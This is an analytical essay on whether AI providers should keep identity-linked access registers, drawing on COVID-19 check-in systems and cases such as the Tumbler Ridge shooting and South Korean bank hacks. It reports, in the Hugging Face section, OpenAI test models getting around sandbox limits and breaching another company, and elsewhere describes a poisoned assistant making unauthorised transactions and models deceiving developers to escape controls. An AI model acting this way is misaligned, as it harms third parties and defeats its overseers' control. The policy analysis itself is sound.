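Suppose an office worker in Singapore tests positive for COVID-19 in March 2021. A contact tracer identifies the days when the worker could have infected others and asks about each one. The worker remembers lunch with a colleague but has forgotten a stop at a food court, which appears in the worker's SafeEntry records.

The tracer now has a venue and needs a time window. The worker checked in at 12:40 and thinks they left at about 13:20. Because check-out is optional, the tracer also includes people who arrived earlier, say from 12:00. An authorised officer retrieves the food court's check-ins from 12:00 to 13:20. Tracers then phone the people on the list, ask where they sat, and tell them whether to quarantine or only watch for symptoms.

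From 10 September 2020, people could do part of this themselves on a public website, which compared their SafeEntry records with the places that confirmed cases had visited. Someone who had been two floors above the food court might never get a call, but could still look up the visit and decide to take a test. No official needed to read that person's records, but the website helped only people who thought to use it.

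### Warning people and naming them

The phone calls and the website both warned people, and a warning does not have to identify anyone. Tracing an attacker requires a different kind of release, in which an investigator learns one person's name and nobody looks at the other entries.

The consequences of a mistake also differ. A diner who gets an unnecessary warning loses an afternoon to a test, but a biologist whom police wrongly link to an attack may lose a job, even if the police later apologise. Warnings can therefore go to too many people without doing much harm, while a query meant to identify someone has to be narrow.

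| AI incident | Whom to reach | Kind of release |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty model version gives wrong drug doses for an hour | Everyone who used it in that hour | Warning |
| Someone tampers with a model so that it puts a security flaw in the code it writes | Every customer who received code from that version | Warning |
| A thief uses a nurse's password | The nurse and the thief | Warning for the nurse, identification of the thief |
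| Someone uses a model to write software that damages a power network | The author of the software | Identification |
| A user describes plans for a shooting | The user, before the attack | Identification, urgently |

A provider can send most warnings without releasing any records. If someone has tampered with version 5.1 of its model, for example, the provider can show a notice to every account that used that version. It can also alert any hospital that used the version, so that the hospital can tell its nurses. To do this, the provider must still have its records from the day of the tampering onward.

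Sometimes investigators cannot tell at first which kind of release they need. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted document that the assistant consults, or instructions hidden in its input. The model's provider later links the behaviour to poisoned training examples. Every client in the access record is then a potential victim. The person who poisoned the data may never have used the service, so revealing the clients' identities to find a culprit could have exposed them for no benefit.

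### What an investigator should have to show

The procedure proposed here combines the pandemic laws with rules that AI companies already apply to government requests. Suppose a power company finds malicious software in its control systems and suspects that the attacker wrote it with an AI model.

Existing company policies are written for investigators who already have a suspect. In its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) asks for the name of the responsible officer, the types of records, a specific time period, and enough information to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". The power company's investigators cannot identify the account, because they are still trying to find it. They have only the software and a rough idea of when someone wrote it.

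Only a severe harm listed in the law, or a serious attempt at one, should trigger a query. Anyone should be able to report it, because the provider's own monitoring will miss some incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A power company, for example, would probably notice damage to its network long before the AI provider heard about it.

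Only a small national unit should be able to send a query, with a named officer responsible for each one. A local detective would have to persuade the unit to send it. This would limit the number of people with access, and staff who handle such cases regularly would be better at judging technical evidence.

The unit would then have to show three things. The first is that a person's use of an AI model probably contributed to the harm. A fault in the model or tampering by an outsider would call for a warning instead.

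The unit also needs evidence that the attacker used this particular provider's model. Watermarks, which are hidden signals in a model's output, can help trace text or images to their source. But the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) warns that people can remove or forge them with fairly simple processing. A forged watermark could send investigators to the wrong company, whose records would contain only innocent users.

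Finally, the unit has to justify the time window. Sidhu and colleagues point out that incident reports often don't make clear how precise a date is, and mention that one remedy is to mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. The same marking would help a judge here. A timestamp inside the malicious software might support a window of one hour, but attackers can fake timestamps, so the unit should say what other evidence supports the window.

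### Approval, emergencies and notice

Before anyone sees a name, the provider should run the query and report only how many users match. A judge can then weigh the seriousness of the harm against the number of people who would be identified. If the number is too high, the unit has to find better evidence and try again. The law could also cap each query at, for example, ten people, and let a judge exceed the cap only for an attack that threatens many lives.

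For data other than content, OpenAI's American company accepts a subpoena, which usually needs no judge. Its Irish company, which serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, requires Irish authorities to get a judge-authorised order. An access record for a user in Dublin is therefore better protected, at least from the user's own government, than the same record for a user in Boston. The Irish rule is the better model for an AI access register, because investigators would query the register mainly to identify someone they do not yet suspect.

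An emergency leaves no time for this. If the attacker is still inside the power company's systems, a duty judge could approve the query by phone, and another judge could review the full evidence within 48 hours. If the second judge found the release unjustified, investigators would have to delete the data and could not use it in court. OpenAI's emergency rules require the agency to explain why it cannot get a legal order in time and how the data would prevent death or serious injury. But those rules leave the decision to OpenAI, whose staff may be reluctant to refuse police during a crisis.

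OpenAI received ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. Some of the other nine may have concerned accounts that did not exist, so the low number of disclosures does not prove that the test for disclosure is strict.

OpenAI says it notifies users before disclosing their data to a government, unless the law forbids it or notice would be dangerous or counterproductive. Its guidance on civil requests sets a similar rule for lawsuits (OpenAI, 2026). Early notice would let whoever attacked the power company destroy evidence, so notice would normally need to be delayed when investigators are searching for an unknown person. The delay should end after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, unless a judge extends it. Everyone whose identity investigators opened should then be notified, including those they quickly ruled out. Otherwise most of the people exposed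 by a bad query would never know.

A notice is useful only if the recipient can act on it. Anyone investigators identify should be able to see the query and the grounds for it, and ask a court to declare the release unlawful. The most common defence would probably be that somebody else was using the account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's appeals process as a way to contest bans and other enforcement decisions. A user who wins such an appeal gets the account back, but this does not undo a report to the police.

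### Publishing the number of requests

OpenAI publishes how many government requests it receives. Requests for non-content data come closest to requests for access records, because OpenAI defines such data to include names, email addresses, payment details and transaction history.

| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 | 71 |
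| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 | 309 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | 794 |

The first row comes from OpenAI's report for that period and the last from its *Trust & transparency* page. Requests grew elevenfold in a year and a half. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed non-content data in 146 of 224 cases, covering 307 accounts, or about two per case.

An AI access register should publish similar figures, along with the number of people whose identities each query revealed. A count of requests alone doesn't show when one was very broad, as the Perth Motorplex order was. National security demands need their own rule. US law lets OpenAI report these only as a range, which was 0–249 for the second half of 2025, so the public cannot tell whether the company received none or nearly as many as all its other requests combined.

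### Serious-incident reports

Laws on AI incidents already require companies to report some harms, but the reports mainly describe what went wrong with a system. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report a "serious incident". Sidhu and colleagues set out the definition, which covers an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

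- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report anything else. On the European Commission's draft form, the provider identifies the product by its database number, serial number and software version. The provider also states when the incident started, ended and was detected, what went wrong and the likely cause, and can give all these details without naming a user.

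A report could still help with a later query. It records the dates and the model version early, and a law could make filing a report automatically freeze the matching access records. If the power company's attacker had used a system that falls under Article 73, the freeze would start within about two days of discovery, while a judge might need weeks to decide whether to release the records. But many reports should never lead to a search for a user. For example, a recruitment system that breaks discrimination law could cause a serious incident under the Act with no attacker involved.

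California's SB 53 has a narrower trigger. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as injury or death caused by stolen model weights (the numbers that determine how a model works) or by a loss of control over a model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, even if nobody has been harmed. New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition. An earlier version of that act would have covered only harms on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

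### What AI forensics adds

Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "AI forensics" to mean investigating an AI system after something has gone wrong. They argue that an investigator's conclusions depend first on what the investigator can access. The provider can examine the model and its training data. A company using the model has its own logs, prompts and settings. An outside regulator often has only the system's inputs and outputs. In their example of a financial firm, these three parties reach conclusions about the same incident with high, medium and low confidence, respectively.

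They also rank evidence by how quickly it disappears, so that investigators collect the most fragile first. Data in the processors running the model comes first, since the next request may overwrite it. The full text that the model received comes second, and service logs fifth. Training data lasts longest, but the people who first notice the harm can rarely get it. The main problem with logs is often that no one kept them. A law requiring access records would ensure that the user's account and the time were recorded, but not the text that the model received.

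Dehghantanha and Homayoun identify another gap, the lack of a verifiable, time-stamped link between a model's behaviour and the exact version and settings that produced it. Without this link, a regulator could test a different model from the one the attacker used if the provider updated it after the attack. The version field in an access record partly fills this gap, but it is only the provider's own statement. The provider could strengthen it by signing each entry at creation, which would make later changes obvious.

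Signing would also help in court. Forensic practice requires a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has handled the evidence. The provider should record a hash of each entry it releases and log each transfer. A defendant's expert could then check that the entry had not changed between the provider's server and the courtroom.

### How many innocent people a query exposes

Suppose, for illustration, that two million people use a provider's service in the week when the attacker wrote the malicious software. The software's timestamp and other evidence point to one hour on 3 March, when 60,000 people were active. Investigators believe only the provider's most capable hacking model could have produced the code, and 1,200 of those users (2%) had it open. The provider then compares the attacker's code with the model's stored output for those 1,200 users and finds three matches.

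| Query | Users who match | Innocent people exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who used the service that week | 2,000,000 | 1,999,999 |
| Active in the hour | 60,000 | 59,999 |
| Using the hacking model in the hour | 1,200 | 1,199 |
| Output matches the attacker's code | 3 | 2 |

The last column assumes that the attacker is among the matches and that investigators reveal the identity of every match at that step. An access record contains the time and the model version, which can narrow the search only to 1,200 people. Investigators do most of the remaining narrowing by comparing outputs, which requires a content log.

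The order of the filters affects privacy even when the result does not change. If the provider runs all of them internally, it can release only the three remaining identities. Giving investigators the list of 1,200 so that they can compare the code themselves would unnecessarily expose the other 1,197 people.

Matching on output alone would be much less precise. Two innocent users among 1,199 matched, perhaps because they asked for similar code, which is a false match rate of about one in 600. At that rate, a search of the whole week's output would return about 3,300 innocent users. Precision also depends on the time window. If the attacker's clock could have been wrong by an hour in either direction, investigators would have to search three hours instead of one, and might expose six innocent people instead of two.

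Investigators can reduce the exposure further by opening one identity at a time. If each of the three people is equally likely to be the attacker, investigators will open one innocent person's identity on average before they find the attacker's. This takes longer because they have to check each person before opening the next identity.

The query can also return names when the attacker is not in the provider's records. If the attacker used another company's model, the provider would probably still find two matches, both innocent, and could not tell from its records that the attacker was missing. A match should therefore justify further investigation but not an arrest.

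A provider could keep hashes of its outputs and look for a match without storing readable conversations. However, a single edit by the attacker would prevent a match. Malicious software also usually reaches its target compiled into processor instructions, which would not match a hash of the original code.

### Cases in which companies traced an account

In the public cases so far, the main evidence has been what users wrote. The Homeland Security warrant for a ChatGPT user is the closest to the query in the example, because investigators had some of the suspect's prompts and ChatGPT's answers but did not know the account. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, considered the warrant properly limited, since hardly anyone else could have entered the same prompt and received the same long answers. OpenAI apparently sent a spreadsheet of data, and the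 government arrested a suspect.

Pfefferkorn compares this with a "reverse keyword warrant" for everyone who searched Google for a certain address. Such a warrant might identify an arsonist, but also party guests, a taxi driver and someone delivering a pizza. With access records alone, the Homeland Security agents would have needed a similarly broad order. Once the prompts had identified the account, an access record with a verified identity could have given them the account holder's name.

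Google received so many warrants for location data that it stopped storing Android users' location history. An AI provider with a legal duty to keep access records could not do the same, so limits on queries become more important.

In another case, the FBI already had a suspect. According to Court Watch's *FBI got Grok to hand over prompts used to create nonconsensual porn*, agents investigating a man accused of harassing a family got a warrant for his conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot. The prompts they received had generated about 200 pornographic videos of a woman who closely resembled the victim's wife. Stanford CIS (2026) points out that the FBI could name the person whose account it wanted, so the request did not put other users at risk. An access record could have shown when the man used Grok but not what he made with it.

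Companies also trace accounts without a request. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a network of Russian origin. The accounts had translated and written material that later appeared on Rybar's social media pages. They also produced batches of short comments, which other accounts posted on X and Telegram. A company needs a copy of the output to connect a ChatGPT account with a public post in this way. Login times might support the link, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so many unrelated people would have been online shortly before each post.

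### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then died by suicide. Six of the victims were under 14, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that about 25 others were injured and that OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

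OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the shooter's account and human reviewers had then examined it (O'Leary, 2026). They banned it for breaking the usage policy but did not find "credible and imminent planning", which was OpenAI's threshold for contacting police. After the shooter's name became public, the company discovered that the same person had used a second account, which it then gave to the police.

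An access register would not have changed OpenAI's decision in June 2025 not to refer the account to the police. Its reviewers had the account and the conversations, and judged that they did not justify a referral. Access records would have shown only when the account was active, which gave no reason for suspicion. If OpenAI had contacted the police, a verified identity could have helped them find the user quickly, especially if the account had only an email address.

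A register might have helped more with the second account. If ChatGPT had required a personhood credential, OpenAI could have recognised the banned user without knowing their name. The encrypted design, however, uses monthly pseudonyms to protect honest users from long-term tracking. This would have made it easier for the banned user to return, because OpenAI could have matched the two accounts only if the second was active in the same month as the ban.

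Serious-incident reporting would not have covered the first flag either, because the EU definition requires harm to have already happened. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries systematically record near misses, but AI has no widely adopted system for this. Even a near-miss report might have reached a regulator months later and without a name.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for contacting police. It no longer requires a user to have mentioned the target, means and timing of an attack, and O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the banned account if it found it today. Looser criteria will also send more harmless people's names to the police. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 flagged accounts belong to people who will attack someone. A strict rule that refers four of them and 1% of the rest gives police 104 names. A looser rule that refers eight of them and 5%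 of the rest gives police about 508. The looser rule identifies twice as many attackers, but it also refers about 500 people who would not have attacked anyone, compared with about 100 under the strict rule.

British Columbia's chief coroner ordered an inquest into the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting that will look at the role of AI, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). In a separate inquiry, the province's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and the company asked a court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The dispute shows why a release procedure should also give an outside body a clear right to see how the company reached its decisions.

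Bill C-34, proposed by Canada's government, would introduce some public oversight of companies' referrals to police. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34*, operators of regulated online services would have to describe how they alert police to serious risks and disclose how often they do so. GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms* explains that a new Digital Safety Commission could also issue guidance on when services should contact police. The disclosed figures would cover referrals that companies make on their own initiative, which a count of government requests leaves out. To judge whether a looser threshold for referrals was worthwhile, the public would also need to know how many of them turned out to involve a real threat.

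## How well the registers worked and what AI access records would miss

A careful release procedure is only worth having if the records help. Governments collected hundreds of millions of check-ins during the pandemic, but that total is weak evidence of how many infections they prevented. The strongest studies tested contact tracing in general, or Bluetooth apps, and many of the figures for check-ins show how rarely officials used them.

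### Faster tracing in Singapore

In February 2021, MDDI reported that TraceTogether and Singapore's other digital tools had together cut the average contact tracing time from four days to less than one and a half. Speed matters because people can pass the virus on before they feel ill. Suppose a diner catches the virus on Monday and becomes infectious on Thursday, and the person who infected them tests positive at noon on Tuesday. If tracing takes four days, it reaches the diner on Saturday, after two days in which they could have infected others, but if it takes less than a day and a half, it reaches them before Thursday.

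The figure does not show how much SafeEntry contributed. It covers several tools at once, and more than 80% of the population had the TraceTogether app or token by then, so proximity data might account for most of the gain. Other things also changed between the two periods it compares. Singapore had hundreds of new cases a day in the spring of 2020 but only a few outside quarantine by January 2021, when its tracers also had months of practice. A smaller caseload would make tracing faster even without digital tools. To isolate the effect of SafeEntry, the government could have introduced it in some districts before others, or had tracers note which tool first identified each contact.

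In September and October 2020, a spreadsheet error in England delayed the referral of nearly 16,000 positive cases to contact tracers. Some areas had many more delayed cases than others for reasons unrelated to their outbreaks, which made a better test of contact tracing possible. Fetzer and Graeber (2021) compared the areas and estimated that the delay led to more than 125,000 extra infections and over 1,500 deaths. This is good evidence that prompt tracing saves lives, but English tracers relied mainly on interviews with patients, so the study provides little evidence about venue registers.

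### Venue alerts in the UK and New Zealand

The NHS COVID-19 app had both Bluetooth contact tracing and venue check-ins. Wymant and colleagues (2021) estimated how many infections the app prevented in England and Wales by the end of 2020. They got about 284,000 by modelling how many people each notified user would otherwise have infected, and about 594,000 by comparing neighbouring areas with different levels of app use. Both estimates concern the app's roughly 1.7 million Bluetooth notifications.

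Users had checked in with the app more than 100 million times by early February 2021, but health officials had flagged only 226 venues by January, or about one for every 400,000 check-ins. One flagged pub could trigger warnings on hundreds of phones. Officials could not see which phones had shown a warning, so they could not find out how many of those users had caught the virus. An AI register with the same privacy protection would be just as hard to evaluate unless its operator published totals.

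In New Zealand, use of the app rose and fell with people's fear of infection. Daily scans passed two million during the Auckland outbreak of August and September 2020, then fell to around half a million over the following summer, when the country had almost no local cases. A register used this way has gaps at the start of an outbreak, when tracers most need to know where the first patients went. New Zealand made record-keeping compulsory at many venues in September 2021.

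### Luca and the price of a little-used system

German health offices made little use of the Luca app. *Der Spiegel* surveyed them in the summer of 2021, and the offices that replied reported only about 60 cases in which Luca data had helped them trace contacts, while registering roughly 130,000 infections over the same period. About half of these offices had never requested any Luca data. The survey missed many offices and covered months with few infections, but its results are hard to reconcile with the promise that the app would relieve overworked tracers.

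Thirteen German states paid more than €20 million in total for Luca, or over €300,000 for each case in the survey. The true cost per case was lower if the other offices used the data more. Entries were also easy to fake. In April 2021 the television satirist Jan Böhmermann checked in to the zoo in Osnabrück around midnight without being there.

Australia's COVIDSafe had some of the strongest legal protection of any contact tracing system, but it achieved even less. The app cost about A$21 million. When the government shut it down in 2022, the government said the app had found two positive cases and 17 close contacts that human tracers had missed. COVIDSafe recorded proximity instead of venues, so it is only indirect evidence about check-ins, but it shows that a government can protect data well and still have little use for it.

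### Western Australia's 217 million check-ins

Western Australia's population was 2.67 million, including over half a million children who did not have to register, according to Morris and Bunn. If each of SafeWA's 1.93 million accounts belonged to a different resident, nearly nine in ten people covered by the rule had signed up, even though police were not actively enforcing it.

The 217 million check-ins in about six months come to roughly four a week for each user. The number of unrecorded visits is unknown, because nobody counted the people who entered without scanning the code. The total also includes any check-ins from the fake accounts that the app allowed at first.

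Contact tracers could have needed only a tiny share of the check-ins, because Western Australia had very few local infections in those months. If ten patients had each visited 20 venues, and 300 other people had checked in to each venue around the same time, tracers would have used 60,000 records, or about one in every 3,600.

A register can be worthwhile even if its records are rarely used, because one missed outbreak could have closed Perth for weeks. But it also burdens people when nobody uses its records. If each check-in took ten seconds, Western Australians spent about 600,000 hours checking in.

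ABC News reported that check-ins held up after the police access became public in June 2021, but its report appeared within two weeks, too early to show a slow decline.

### Which adversaries an identity check would catch

Account identification is already in commercial use, but it may not work against someone determined to avoid it. Ansari's twelve test cases combine three levels of capability with four roles, including the fine-tuner, who retrains an existing model, for example to remove its safeguards.

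| Adversary | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Deployer | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate |
| User | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate |
| Fine-tuner | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Identification does not apply to half the cases, because developers and fine-tuners do their work before anyone sends a request through an account. It is adequate in two of the other six. It fails against a deployer with the resources of a state, which can run models on its own machines, where no vendor keeps logs. It also fails against the most capable users, who Ansari says include intelligence services and sophisticated criminal networks. Ansari rates ordinary usage metering as adequate against those same users, probably because a meter counts a request no matter who sent it, while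 an identity check works only if the identity is genuine.

The ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second person checked a sample of the readiness ratings, but those concern whether the technology exists, not whom it would catch. The table also doesn't show how common each adversary is. "Adequate in two cases" could describe most of the misuse that investigators see if unskilled users cause most incidents, but it describes the part that matters least if the worst harm comes from states and organised criminals.

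### Ways to stay out of the register

Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and run it on their own computer. Ansari points out that nobody else can monitor this use, because the requests don't pass through a network or company. Some decentralised services also split a single request among many strangers' machines, so each machine handles only a fragment. Ansari's fallback is to govern the chips that run the models, but that would not reveal who typed a particular request.

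On a company's own service, an attacker can borrow, steal, or buy an account from somebody who has passed the identity check. The register then holds the account owner's name instead of the attacker's. This is worse than an entry with no name, because investigators have a reason to believe the name is right.

Buying AI access through a reseller hides the customer from the provider, and a foreign service may keep good records that a domestic court cannot obtain. Visitors to a Perth café had no similar alternatives, because every café in the state had to keep a register and going to one abroad was not practical.

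Together, these gaps could exclude most incidents. Suppose that 100 serious incidents involve AI in a year. In 40 of them the attacker ran an open-weight model privately, in ten the attacker used a foreign service that will not cooperate, and in five no outside user was involved. If the attackers in 60% of the remaining 45 used accounts in their own names, the register could be used to identify the attacker in 27. If records are kept for 90 days, then with the discovery times assumed earlier they would still exist for 63% of these, or 17 incidents.

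All these shares are invented, but they show which improvements would help. Doubling the retention period to 180 days would raise the total from 17 to about 23, but would mean holding twice as many records. Stricter checks that increased the share of genuine accounts from 60% to 90% would instead raise the total to about 26 if no attackers switched to open-weight models in response, though some probably would.

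### The attack on Hugging Face

An AI company can cause an incident even when no outside user is involved. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into some of its systems. Hugging Face did not yet know which model the agent used, according to Willison (2026). Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agent was its own.

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) reports that they included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both running with weaker safeguards for the test. Kolas writes that two models got around the test environment's security limits and reached the open internet. In *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, Fatimah (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling it a "significant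 security incident".

If Hugging Face had identified GPT-5.6 Sol in those five days and investigators had asked OpenAI for a list of everyone using it at the time, the list would have contained only innocent customers. The unreleased model would not have appeared in customers' records.

A record of OpenAI's internal tests would have been more useful. It could show which team had started which model, when, and whether the test computers could reach the internet. A law on access records could require companies to log their own use of dangerous models in the same format as customers' sessions. Such a log would still not settle who was to blame, because an employee who starts a routine test has not chosen to attack anyone, and the fault may lie with whoever designed the test environment.

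In a similar case that took longer to become public, Australia said in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health statistics portal in June. Officials may have known earlier, but an investigator who first heard of the breach in September would have found no entries from June in a register that deletes them after 30 days.

### How CrowdStrike looked for the South Korean bank attacker

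In late September 2026, an attacker began breaking into South Korean banks. By 9 October, at least nine banks had disclosed attacks or been named in press reports as targets, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026). Shinhan Bank said the attack had compromised the personal information of about 25,000 customers. The attacker used ARTEX, an open-source Chinese program that looks for weaknesses in computer networks by sending requests to separate AI models such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek.

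The US security company CrowdStrike published its findings in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that the investigation began with a network address that linked all the attacks. The server at that address ran ARTEX and had a folder that anyone on the internet could open. The folder contained a document with hacking instructions in Chinese for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

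The document mentioned a second server, in Hong Kong, whose folders were open too and held the histories of the attacker's AI sessions. In one session, the user had asked Claude to write a CV for a security researcher and supplied an age, an education and a home city in Guangdong province. CrowdStrike thought the details were probably the attacker's and that the suspect was 26.

This evidence falls well short of proof. *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike could not confirm the link to the suspect. A man who answered a phone number in the company's report told Reuters that he knew nothing about it. An attacker could also plant somebody else's details in a session, just as a café visitor could write down a neighbour's phone number.

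Avis (2026) argues in *Papers at the Front Door* that the case shows an identity register would have done no better, since the attacker had not tried to hide. That is probably right about how CrowdStrike found its suspect. The sessions were useful because of what the user had written in them, which an access record would have omitted. But investigators cannot count on the next attacker to leave folders open. A more careful attacker would also take more care over the account, so the case gives little reason to expect that an identity check would identify someone who left no files exposed.

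An access record could still have helped police test the lead. If the attacker's AI account had a verified phone number, they could have checked whether the number belonged to the man in Guangdong. But finding the account would have been difficult. ARTEX relied mainly on a DeepSeek model, which the attacker probably reached through a reseller, according to CrowdStrike's findings as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026). DeepSeek's records might show only the reseller's account.

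The attacker also ran Claude Code with Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6. Anthropic might have no record of those sessions, even though Claude Code is its tool. South Korean police would therefore have needed information from DeepSeek, the reseller, Zhipu and xAI, which operate under at least two foreign legal systems.

Cooperation is even less likely if a government is behind an attack, because it has no reason to help foreign police search its companies' records. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a spying operation that combined ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model against high-value targets. CrowdStrike uses the name "Panda" for groups it links to China.

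ARTEX's author withdrew the AI hacking tool on 8 October. Modified copies and a paid edition remained in use, and one copy contained a backdoor, according to an FBI alert reported in YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). Open-weight models have the same problem, because the developer cannot make later users register once people have copied the files.

### What identity checks would cost honest users

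Identity checks create collections of documents that thieves want. The roughly 70,000 people affected by the Discord breach had sent in identity documents because software had wrongly flagged them as possible minors. AI companies that ask flagged users for a passport would likewise collect documents from people flagged by mistake. Kolas adds that selfies and facial data carry a lasting risk, because people cannot change their faces as they can change a password.

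The scale of this risk depends on how many people have to register. Suppose a service checks the documents of ten million users, and the firm storing the documents has a 1% chance each year of leaking the whole collection. That would expose an average of 100,000 people a year. If the register helped to solve 20 cases a year, an average of 5,000 people would be exposed for each case solved.

If only the 200,000 users of the most dangerous models had to register, the average would fall to 2,000 exposed people a year. Even if the register then solved only ten cases, 200 people would be exposed for each one. These numbers are also invented, but narrow coverage exposes fewer people per solved case whenever dangerous models have a small share of the users and a large share of the serious incidents.

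People may also avoid lawful uses if they know that a service records their names. Penney (2016) compared visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism before and after the 2013 revelations about surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Visits dropped immediately after the revelations and then continued to decline, although reading the articles was legal. Other events during that time could have contributed to the decline. An open register with strict limits might also worry people less than secret surveillance.

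A biologist who studies dangerous viruses might hesitate to use an AI service that records access. So might a journalist who wants to know how an attack on a power network works, or a patient with an embarrassing illness. If they switch to an open-weight model, the register has driven away honest users without adding any protection.

Some people cannot register. The World Bank estimated that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity. Others have documents that a company will not accept, such as a student card or a refugee's papers. Singapore could issue free TraceTogether tokens because it already had a record of nearly everyone who lived there, but an American AI company has no such record of a student in Malawi.

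Organisations could vouch for their members. The student's university could hold the identity record and send requests under its own account, as the hospital does for its nurses. This would not help freelancers, people out of work, or dissidents who would be in danger if a local institution knew what they were doing.

### The case for records with gaps

Supporters of access records can accept most of these gaps and still want the records. Banks' records miss cash, but police still use them to solve fraud. Even an imperfect check makes attackers buy stolen accounts or set up their own computers, and each step costs money and gives them another chance to make a mistake. The South Korean case suggests that even people who breach several banks can be careless.

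AI may also increase the number of attackers whom records can catch. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said the attacks on the banks were significant because AI let one person hit many targets in a very short time. If AI lets less capable people do serious damage, they will account for more of the damage, and Ansari rates identification as adequate against them.

Companies can also limit the checks to the most dangerous uses. Avis reports that Anthropic's expanded cybersecurity programme verifies organisations that want fewer restrictions on security work and retains their data to watch for misuse. The looser restrictions give these customers a reason to accept a record, whereas users of a general chatbot would get nothing extra for accepting one.

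Ansari gives another reason for governments to care about records of use. Most countries have few of the data centres that train advanced models, so they have little influence over training. They may be able to regulate only how models are used within their borders. Such a government might prefer a partial register to no say at all.

None of these replies addresses displacement. If records drive a capable attacker from a monitored service to a privately run model that is almost as good, they protect the service's reputation more than the public. Records are most useful when the hosted model can do something that freely available models cannot, so the list of services that need a register would have to change as open-weight models catch up.

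### Differences that weaken the precedent

People accepted check-in registers partly because they were emergency measures. Western Australia ended its public health emergency in November 2022. Morris and Bunn point out that the orders behind its register never came before the state's Parliament or appeared in the official gazette. Urgency excused these omissions, but it could not excuse them for a permanent register of AI users. A permanent register would also record people's habits over decades instead of one or two years, under governments that nobody can foresee when the law is passed.

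High take-up, as in Western Australia, is also less useful for finding a culprit than for warning people. If nine in ten visitors check in, a tracer can reach most of the people at risk, but an attacker will try hard to be among those who don't check in.

Geography also helped the pandemic registers. Singapore ran one system for a small island, and Western Australia controlled who crossed its border. The virus spread between people in the same room, so the relevant venue and its visitors were always under the same government. In the bank case, by contrast, the victims were in South Korea, the suspect was probably in China, and a server was in Hong Kong. The attacker could also switch from a Chinese model to an American one by changing a setting.
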